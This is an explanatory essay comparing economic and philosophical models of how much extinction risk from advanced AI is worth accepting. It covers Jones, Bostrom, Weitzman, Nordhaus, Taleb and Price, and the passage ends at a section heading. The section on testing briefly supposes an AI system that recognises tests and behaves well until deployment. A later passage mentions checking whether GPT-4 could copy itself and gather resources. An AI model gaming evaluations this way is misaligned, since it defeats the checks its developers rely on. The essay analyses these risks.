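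In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more risk from AI than rich ones. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may like risk more than the average person does. So the people who stand to gain most from faster growth are not the ones deciding whether to take the risk, and nothing in the model ensures that they would share in that growth. If the new income went mainly to the owners of AI companies, the poor would bear the same risk of extinction for much less benefit.

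The formula also gives wrong results for the very poor. With gamma at 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/*c*, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. With gamma at 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Taken literally, this means that a large part of humanity would be better off dead, which is plainly false. The error arises because Jones fits the curve to a single number from a rich country, so his results are best understood as describing how a typical American might weigh the gamble.

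### How much to spend on making AI safer

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on lowering the risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he grants that this may not have been the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this comes to 5–10% of income a year. Even the existing-people view therefore gives a reason to spend money on lowering the risk.

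That is the most it could be worth paying to remove the whole risk, but how much to spend depends on how far spending reduces it. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over the next decade, and no amount of spending can eliminate more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

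The main example is inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 per person, but spending a year's GDP on it would cost about $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost more than a year and a half of GDP and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. The model appears to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If both cover ten years, the best amount to spend in this example is zero.

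Spending could still be justified if the risk were larger or safety measures were cheaper. If the risk were 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, spending a year's GDP would lower it by 1.25 percentage points under the same assumptions. That reduction would be worth $125,000 per person, more than it would cost.

A smaller programme would also need to reduce the risk by much less to justify its cost. Jones thinks that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. That is roughly $300 per American, or $3,000 over ten years. With each life valued at $10 million, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. A *New York Times* article from November 2025, reprinted by DT Next, put actual spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

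It is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari points out that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops, so a government can't choose its safety budget separately from the pace of development. Jones's own list of possible strategies includes slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research. He also asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, since the laboratories would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

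## Longer lives against the risk of extinction

In Jones's models, the prospect of longer lives justifies far more extinction risk than the prospect of higher incomes does. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* begins by counting only years of life. It takes the existing-people view and examines when to launch a superintelligence that might cure ageing or kill everyone.

Bostrom prefers a comparison with heart surgery to one with Russian roulette. Without a bypass, a patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any given day but keeps growing. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years.

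The 170,000 deaths each day correspond to the untreated disease. They count against caution if an earlier success would have prevented deaths like these, even if the cures came years after the launch. If the cures took ten years, launching a year later would delay them by a year, and roughly another 62 million people would die in that time. But if the launch would have killed everyone, the same delay gives eight billion people another year of life.

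### Forty years against 1,400

Worldwide life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

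These two lifespans give the break-even risk of 97% worked out earlier. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing was hard to treat, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the break-even risk would be two thirds.

Bostrom's calculation shows only when a launch would raise average life expectancy. He does not present 97% as a risk worth taking, although the heading of his table calls such risks "acceptable". A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone immediately would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. The calculation also treats a person's thousandth year as equal to their next one, and it compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models change these assumptions, and he writes that even the full analysis does not by itself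 support any particular policy.

### When to launch

A patient might put off an operation until surgeons have a safer method. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk from AI by a fixed fraction each year, while other causes kill 2.5% of people a year.

Suppose the risk of extinction at launch is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%. Each person has a 97.5% chance of surviving that year, so their chance of reaching the long life rises to 53.6%, and waiting is better. If the risk is only 10%, waiting raises the chance of success from 90% to 91%, but each person's chance of reaching the long life falls to 88.7%, so launching now is better.

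Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (0.025), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. The waiting times below come from Bostrom's results, and the thresholds from his formula.

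| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if AI safety improves very fast and achieves little if it improves very slowly. For example, if the risk of extinction falls by only 1% a year, people who want to live as long as possible should launch advanced AI immediately, even at a risk of 50%.

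But the model overstates the harm of a short delay. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The model's 2.5% is an average over the remaining lives of everyone now alive, and most of their deaths are decades away. With a death rate of 0.75% and a current risk of 10%, waiting a year gives each person a 90.3% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 90% for launching now, so waiting becomes the better choice. Even on the existing-people view, the first several years of delay are therefore less harmful than Bostrom's table implies.

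### Discounting, quality of life and aversion to risk

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The table shows how they change the break-even risk if safety never improves, and the best launch date if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The waiting times are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk without safety progress | Best wait | Risk at launch |
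|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Same discounting, and life twice as good after success | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Same again, with gamma at 0.26 | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting here means caring less about a year simply because it comes later. It favors delaying the launch because most of the years people could gain are centuries away, while the years they could lose would come much sooner.

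The better life would be after a successful launch, the sooner it is worth launching, but only up to a point, because a better life also makes it more important to improve the chance of success. If safety improves by a tenth a year and people discount the future by 3% a year, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above 34%, even if life after success would be infinitely good. Once life after success is much better, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people also dislike waiting for the better life. If life would be twice as good, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% shortens the best wait from 6.7 years to 5.7.

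Gamma measures aversion to risk. Jones applied it to consumption, but Bostrom applies it to years of life, after discounting and adjusting for quality. He takes a gamma of 0.26 from studies in health economics, which makes value proportional to the number of years raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling the years then multiplies their value by only 1.67, so a gamble on a longer life looks worse and the best launch date moves later.

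Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone with a gamma of 0.26 and no discounting would also refuse, but would accept a 60% chance of doubling their remaining lifespan and a 40% chance of immediate death. Most people seem far more cautious than that, so a gamma of 0.26 may be too low for such decisions.

### Fast development, then a pause

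In the models so far, a superintelligence is ready to launch at any time. Bostrom's later models divide the wait into the years before the capability exists and a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

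Suppose launching today would carry a 20% risk, the capability is five years away, and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If nobody can change the date of arrival, the best plan is to pause for about nine months and launch at a risk of 9.4%. If developers can speed up at will, the best plan is to skip the five-year wait, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. This plan accepts about one more percentage point of risk to launch four and a half years sooner. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying no longer helps in this scenario.

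Bostrom's advice depends on the schedule he assumes. The pauses that appear most often in his results last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, and each ends exactly when he assumes progress slows down. He gives plausible reasons to expect a burst of progress, but no data on how large it would be or how long it would last. Without a burst, developers who had hurried would have had less time to make the system safe.

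It is also unclear who could carry out the pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use its lead over its rivals to pause, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that lead at a few months, which is less than the 1.3 years that is often optimal in his model. A longer pause would need governments, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. Work might continue in secret or move to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability might jump suddenly and more dangerously when it ended.

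The best length for the pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If systems just short of superintelligence spread new bioweapons, waiting would become more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. If ordinary medicine reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the pause should be longer. Such medicine extends the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the capability already exists, the starting risk is 50% and later safety progress is slow. The best pause becomes 14.9 years if people also discount the future by only 1.5% a year.

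In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant complained that he treats this kind of medicine as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom, replying to a similar comment, agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay but said that progress so far has been slow. The complaint is fair, because the surgery comparison is much weaker if another treatment may become available.

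### Letting tests decide

A pause of fixed length can't be adjusted to what developers learn during it. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Developers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

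If we ignore the safety work between tests, one pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because systems that look safe are no longer delayed as long as dangerous ones, but it also slightly raises the risk.

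Bostrom stresses that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. The model also assumes that dangerous systems usually fail the tests. A system that recognised a test and behaved well until deployment would pass, and each pass would make its developers more confident without good reason.

### What a thousand years are worth

The 97% figure depends on counting all 1,400 years equally. Suppose instead that *L* years of life are worth 1 − e^(−*L*/50). Each year then adds about 2% less than the year before, and the total never exceeds 1. Forty years are worth 0.55 and 1,400 years are worth almost exactly 1, so the break-even risk is 1 − 0.55, or about 45%.

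Other rates of decline give very different answers:

| How fast extra years lose value | Break-even risk for 60 years of life | Break-even risk for 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 33% | 97% |
| 1% a year | 27% | 67% |
| 2% a year | 21% | 45% |
| 4% a year | 12% | 20% |

If each extra year of life is worth 4% less than the one before, the break-even risk is only eight percentage points higher for ending ageing than for a modest medical advance. Bostrom tries a much flatter curve of the same shape, with about 250 in place of 50, and finds launch dates similar to those with a gamma of 0.26. He sets the curve's steepness to match the health studies, but those provide little evidence of how much people would value a ninth century of life.

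Bostrom discusses a more extreme view, which he calls the "full cup", that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. On this view, a 30-year-old who would otherwise live to 70 should accept almost no risk for a longer life, though perhaps some for a better one. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and poor prospects that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that a thousand extra years are worth 50 times as much as 20.

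### Old and young

Life expectancy varies around the average of 40 more years, so the best launch date for one person may be terrible for another. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live eight more years should want to launch at any risk below 54%, and therefore immediately. Someone who expects to live 60 more years should wait until the risk has fallen to 13%, which takes nearly 13 years. By then, about 80% of the people who expected to live eight more years would have died.

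Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He adds that sick, poor and miserable people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, and he argues that they therefore favour launching sooner.

This argument identifies the worst off by how their lives would go without superintelligence. It looks weaker if we identify them by how their lives would actually turn out. If the launch failed, young children would have some of the shortest lives, losing decades that the old have already had. Someone who cares most about preventing very short lives could reasonably want a later launch.

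People also care about their families. A grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only concern for people already alive, and says he also cares about future generations.

### Consent

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He grants that requiring everyone's informed consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He doubts that they would. He expects that most ordinary people would respond with disbelief instead of a number if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

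Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said in the forum discussion that the analysis seems to leave the decision about surgery to a social planner rather than the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that analysing the trade-offs first still helps. One can work out how a launch date would affect various interests without settling who should choose it.

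That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but the comparison with surgery still has a problem, because a patient who consents to surgery risks only their own life. Launching a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, including those who had refused, and a company that stood to profit might make the decision.

Some participants in the discussion also pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death. Bostrom's models count failure only as the loss of the remaining years. Suppose that one failure in ten gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good. The average failure would then be worth −140 years, and the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 88%. If extra years lost 2% of their value each year, the break-even risk would fall from 45% to 41%. To change the conclusion, such futures would have to be more common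 among failures or involve much more intense suffering.

### Whether humanity continues

Kulveit also argued that a count of healthy years leaves out some of people's preferences, such as not wanting the world to end. Bostrom agreed, but said this preference belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had set aside and might never write.

Oliver Habryka, another critic, thought the omission was too large to ignore. He argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also suggested asking politicians to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He predicted that nearly all of them would call this a catastrophe, though little would be wrong with it on a view that counts only the welfare of people now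 alive.

Bostrom replied that governments still act more as if they served existing citizens than as if they served all possible future people equally, for example by spending far more on current consumption than on preventing climate change. Another participant cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. These are good reasons to doubt that most people give future generations anything like equal weight, but they don't show that people give them no weight, and a little may be enough to change the answer.

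One participant tested this with Bostrom's formula. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people should launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of all future generations, they could wait 11 years and expect to live about 1,008 years. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

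### Ten million years of delay

The impersonal view gives future generations full weight. Bostrom (2003) worked out its consequences in *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. If ten billion people could live around each of its ten trillion stars, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives per second.

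Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety before speed, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

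His 2026 model gives a very different trade-off between risk and delay. If the risk of extinction is 20%, reducing it by one percentage point adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy. A year's delay subtracts about 27 years, because it carries a 2.5% chance of missing out on an 80% chance of 1,400 years. Reducing the risk by one point therefore justifies only about six months of delay.

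The figure of ten million years holds only if waiting is itself safe. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, as assumed earlier, and superintelligence would remove it, then reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about ten years. That is still far longer than the existing-people view would allow, but a government could at least imagine it.

*Astronomical Waste* already argued that people who count only existing lives should put more emphasis on speed, since existing people benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. The 2026 paper adds numbers to that argument, so Bostrom has not simply changed his mind.

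### Use as a case for speed

In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract of Bostrom's new paper. In it, Bostrom mentions a "person-affecting stance" without explaining it and writes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily mistake this for his overall verdict.

Häggström thinks the restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then say he was only exploring one ethical view. Häggström argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postpone the other. He especially fears the published analysis will influence people like Amodei, who already want to move fast.

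When Kulveit raised the same worry in the forum discussion, Bostrom conceded that it was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. Habryka objected that Bostrom had argued for his ethical assumptions in his earlier papers on the impersonal view, but in the new one he often presents his conclusions as simply true, without making them conditional on its assumptions.

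## Fat tails, ruin and aversion to risk

Jones and Bostrom both rely on averages. Some economists and philosophers think averaging can make catastrophic risks look too acceptable, because the average may have no limit, or because anyone who keeps taking such risks will eventually lose everything.

### When the average has no limit

A distribution has a thin tail if outcomes quickly become rarer as they get more extreme, and a fat tail if they become rarer only slowly. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives body weight as an example of a thin tail and wealth as an example of a fat one. Nobody weighs more than about ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has thin tails, an outcome more than three standard deviations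 above the average happens only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021).

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance can turn a thin tail into a fat one. Suppose that outcomes follow a bell curve, and we are 90% sure that the standard deviation is 1 but think it might be 3. The chance of an outcome more than 6 above the average is one in a billion if the standard deviation is 1, and 2.3% if it is 3. Overall the chance is about one in 440, nearly all of it from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3. If we know of no upper limit on the standard deviation, the tail can become fat. Collecting more data only partly solves the problem, because extreme events are too rare for us to estimate their frequency well.

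Weitzman applied this to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Using 22 published studies and an allowance for feedbacks such as methane from thawing soil, he guessed that eventual warming had a 5% chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude" and argued that their crudeness made the danger more serious.

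Weitzman's "dismal theorem" depends on how fast disasters become less likely as they become worse. Imagine a series of possible disasters with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the first causes a loss of 1.5 and each is 1.5 times as bad as the one before, the expected loss adds up to 3. If the first causes a loss of 2 and each is twice as bad as the one before, every disaster adds 1 to the expected loss, which therefore has no limit. In Weitzman's model, the harm rises fast enough that the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption has no limit, because that unit would be worth so much to people who had lost nearly everything. Taken literally, the theorem implies that a society should pay almost any price to insure itself.

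Weitzman didn't think the true price was infinite. To get a finite answer, he assumed that extinction has a value of 0 and that survival at today's consumption is worth some multiple of that consumption. With gamma at 2, this gives the same formula as Jones's, except that Jones used a multiple of 6 for a year of life. Weitzman suggested about 100 for a person's whole life and presumably far more for civilisation. The multiple almost completely determines how much a society should pay to remove a 0.5% risk of extinction:

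| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own figure, and the others follow from his formula. The table supports his view better than the infinite result does. Setting a limit removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on that limit, and nobody knows where it should be.

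He also worried that the theorem, which he called a "generalized precautionary principle", might stop all progress if people took it too literally. His list of nightmares comparable to climate change included pandemics, nanotechnology and "runaway computer systems". He thought climate change was the most worrying of them, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition.

### Nordhaus's reply

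The Yale economist William Nordhaus objects in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that a fat tail isn't enough to produce the dismal result; the loss must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He illustrates how strange this condition is with an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss has no limit, we should pay even if the chance of impact is one in 10^1,000,000.

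Nordhaus also checked how fat the tail of economic disasters has been, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods. For most of his data, a collapse that left half as much output as another was at least eight times less likely. With gamma at 2, each halving of remaining output only doubles the loss, so the expected loss stays finite. It would become infinite only if gamma were about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally find.

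This evidence is useful for climate change but has little bearing on AI. When a country collapsed, its neighbours could still trade with it, send aid and take in refugees. No historical record includes a collapse that left nobody able to help. The few largest falls in the data also had a fatter tail than the rest.

Another part of Nordhaus's reply applies more directly to AI. He notes that the theorem concerns how bad the world's prospects are and does not compare policies. If no policy can affect the very worst outcomes, they make no difference to the choice, however bad they are. And if every policy leaves some chance of an unlimited loss, every policy has the same infinitely bad expected value, so the theorem can't be used to rank them. For example, a world that refuses to build superintelligence would still have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

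*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), a later version of the argument, found no universal rule for when to trust cost-benefit analysis. In the same debate, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the details. Their positions were closer than the theorem's name suggests, since both wanted analysts to study rare disasters rather than leave them out of their models.

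Jones's and Bostrom's models count extinction as a terrible but finite loss, so extinction alone doesn't produce the dismal result in them. The expected loss from AI can be unlimited only if the future that extinction would destroy has unlimited value, or if there is no limit to how much worse than extinction some futures could be.

### If the good tail is fat too

The uncertainty in Weitzman's model applies to growth in both directions. Measured from the middle of the distribution, a thousandfold rise in consumption is exactly as likely as a thousandfold fall. Only the fall matters, because of how the model values consumption. With gamma at 2 and no floor, a thousandfold rise from today's level adds about 1 to Jones's measure of a year's value, while a thousandfold fall subtracts 999.

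A lower gamma reverses this. With gamma at 0.5, the rise adds 61 and the fall subtracts only 1.9. The good tail then dominates, and the same fat-tailed uncertainty makes the expected value of the future positive infinity. A planner who compared total expected value would have as strong an argument for recklessness as the dismal theorem gives for caution. This is a real possibility, because Lashkari's evidence on what people pay for safety implied a gamma between 0.3 and 0.8.

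If value has neither a ceiling nor a floor, the expected value may not exist. Suppose that good outcomes are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and that bad outcomes have the same sizes and probabilities. Each good outcome then adds one half to the total, and each bad one subtracts one half. Counting the first ten of each gives 0, counting ten good and 20 bad gives −5, and counting 20 good and ten bad gives +5. Since both series go on forever, no stopping point is the correct one, and the expected value is undefined.

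The dismal theorem therefore favours caution about AI only on a view where value has an upper limit but no lower one, or at least can fall much further than it can rise. The same assumption made the worst futures so much worse than the best ones are good, and it needs the same defence here. Fat tails make the assumption more important, but they give no independent reason to accept it. Humanity can also reach only a finite part of the universe, so in practice the totals would be enormous and extremely uncertain rather than infinite.

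### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues base their case for precaution on repeated exposure to ruin, so it doesn't depend on gamma. They define ruin as a loss from which a system can't recover, like a gambler's loss of the last coin. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of surviving. With the risk in their own example, one in 10,000, the chance of survival falls to 37% after 10,000 exposures. In the long run ruin is almost certain, even if each risk looked reasonable on its own.

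They conclude that we should treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it. Their version of the precautionary principle forbids an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public unless we are nearly certain it is safe, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. But they apply it only to harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone. That excludes small-scale nuclear power, because a meltdown is local, and crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause everyone else's.

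The restriction makes the principle more sensible than a rule against all risk, but it is still hard to apply. Taleb and colleagues think that genetically modified crops clearly fall under the principle, because modified genes can spread and natural selection has not tested them. Weitzman, who was at least as worried about fat tails, thought such crops were far less dangerous than climate change, because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. Since people who share this concern disagree about genetically modified crops, they will probably also disagree about which AI systems threaten ruin.

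The arithmetic also assumes that the risk stays the same. If the first exposure carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving all of them, even infinitely many, is about 98%. Ruin is inevitable only if the risks don't shrink fast enough. Safety research could reduce the risks fast enough, but more capable systems could increase them.

Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that would apply even to a single exposure. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. They treat gains as finite, and conclude that no gain can justify any chance of ruin. This argument is much weaker. Extinction destroys an infinite future only if humanity would otherwise have had one. With the background risk of 0.1% a year assumed earlier, humanity would lose about 1,000 years on average. If the future could be infinite, a technology that made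 it more secure would also bring an infinite gain. And every available option carries some chance of extinction, so a rule that counts any such chance as infinitely bad gives no way to choose between them.

### One exposure or many

The ruin argument is strongest if building advanced AI means taking the same kind of risk repeatedly. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, suggests that it does. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept a risk of up to 2% that continued AI development would end humanity. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to individual models, because if 2% is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's releases. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

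This calculation treats the releases as independent, but some risks depend on a single unknown fact. If there is a 1% chance that a certain chemical reaction would destroy the world, then performing it 100 times is no more dangerous than performing it once, because it either destroys the world the first time or never does. The chance of surviving all 100 is then 99%, instead of the 37% it would be if the risks were independent.

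Most real cases are probably in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every release carries a 2% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any, so that the first release has an average risk of 1%. The chance of surviving 100 releases is then 57%. Surviving all 100 would also lower the chance that the danger is real from 50% to 12%, but surviving one would lower it only to 49.5%. Taleb and colleagues make the same point about Russian roulette, which isn't safe merely because the player survived the last round.

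Successive AI models also differ from one another, unlike successive spins. A model too weak to take over the world will not do so whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about how a stronger one would behave. The step to superintelligence might therefore be a single large risk after many small ones. It would be the last such risk if the first superintelligence were safe and could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. But if ten developers each built their own, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing catastrophically, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only about 60%.

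Refusing to build superintelligence also leaves humanity exposed to background risk, as Aaronson argued in defending his 2%. That risk compounds too, so at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%. Suppose that superintelligence carried a one-time risk of 10% and, if it succeeded, removed the background risk. A society that refused it would have a better chance of surviving any period up to 105 years, but a worse chance of surviving longer periods. If superintelligence only halved the background risk, the crossover would come at about 210 years. If the background risk were 0.01% a year and superintelligence removed it, the crossover would come after more than 1,000 years.

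Few people alive today would reach even the earliest of these dates, so for them the comparison favours refusing the gamble unless AI also brings longer or better lives. For people who care about the distant future, the ruin argument can favour taking it, because repeated risks from any source deserve special attention and a one-time risk that ends them may be worth taking.

Taleb and colleagues would resist this. They compare the argument that genetically modified crops would prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They think there are simpler ways to reduce hunger, and that adding a new technology to fix a danger tends to create new dangers. They also think it is usually wiser to remove the cause of the threat. That is good advice if governments can reduce the background risk by other means, such as dismantling nuclear weapons or restricting dangerous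 research on viruses, but it is less helpful if they have tried for decades and failed. Life's survival for more than three billion years is strong evidence that natural risks are small, but it is almost no evidence about the risk from weapons that have existed for under a century.

### How unlikely a disaster has to be before we can ignore it

A more modest rule does not treat ruin as infinitely bad. Price (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He thinks someone who wants to dismiss a risk to everyone needs far better evidence than someone who wants to investigate it. Similarly, emergency rooms keep many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending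 home someone who is having a heart attack would be much worse.

Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one in every ten million flights. Nearly every estimate of AI risk is far above this limit. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times as high.

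The number is less strict than it seems, because a one-in-ten-million risk that everyone dies means 800 expected deaths. If humanity took that risk as often as aeroplanes take off, it would probably be extinct within 100 days. Yet if the permitted risk fell in exact proportion as the number of lives at stake rose, the limit might be impossible to meet. Price reports that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, which carried seven people when *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The same number of expected deaths, spread over eight billion people, would allow a risk of about one in 100 trillion. No test or argument could make anyone that confident that a new technology was safe. Even for the shuttle, NASA's own engineers put the risk at about one in 100, a thousand times their managers' target.

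Price's rule is most convincing as a rule about what to investigate. Whether to reject a technology whose risk is above the bar also depends on its benefits and the alternatives. The case for investigating small chances also applies to very large benefits. If AI had a 1% chance of ending most disease, it would be a mistake to ignore that chance.

Häggström compares the release of new AI models with an earlier case in which people knowingly took a risk with everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it wouldn't, and three of them looked into it more closely. Their report, dated 1946, after the test had taken place, found ignition very unlikely but ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström sees an eerie similarity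 in OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model. That report concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risks needed further research, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know this, so the good result doesn't prove that they made a good decision. The comparison is fair as a criticism of how they decided, but less useful as a guide to the size of the risk. The physicists could calculate how much energy the reaction would release and how much it would lose, and they worried about errors in that calculation. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable system will do, so confident reassurance is harder to justify. One test could also settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, whereas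 the safe release of GPT-4 settled very little about its successors.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

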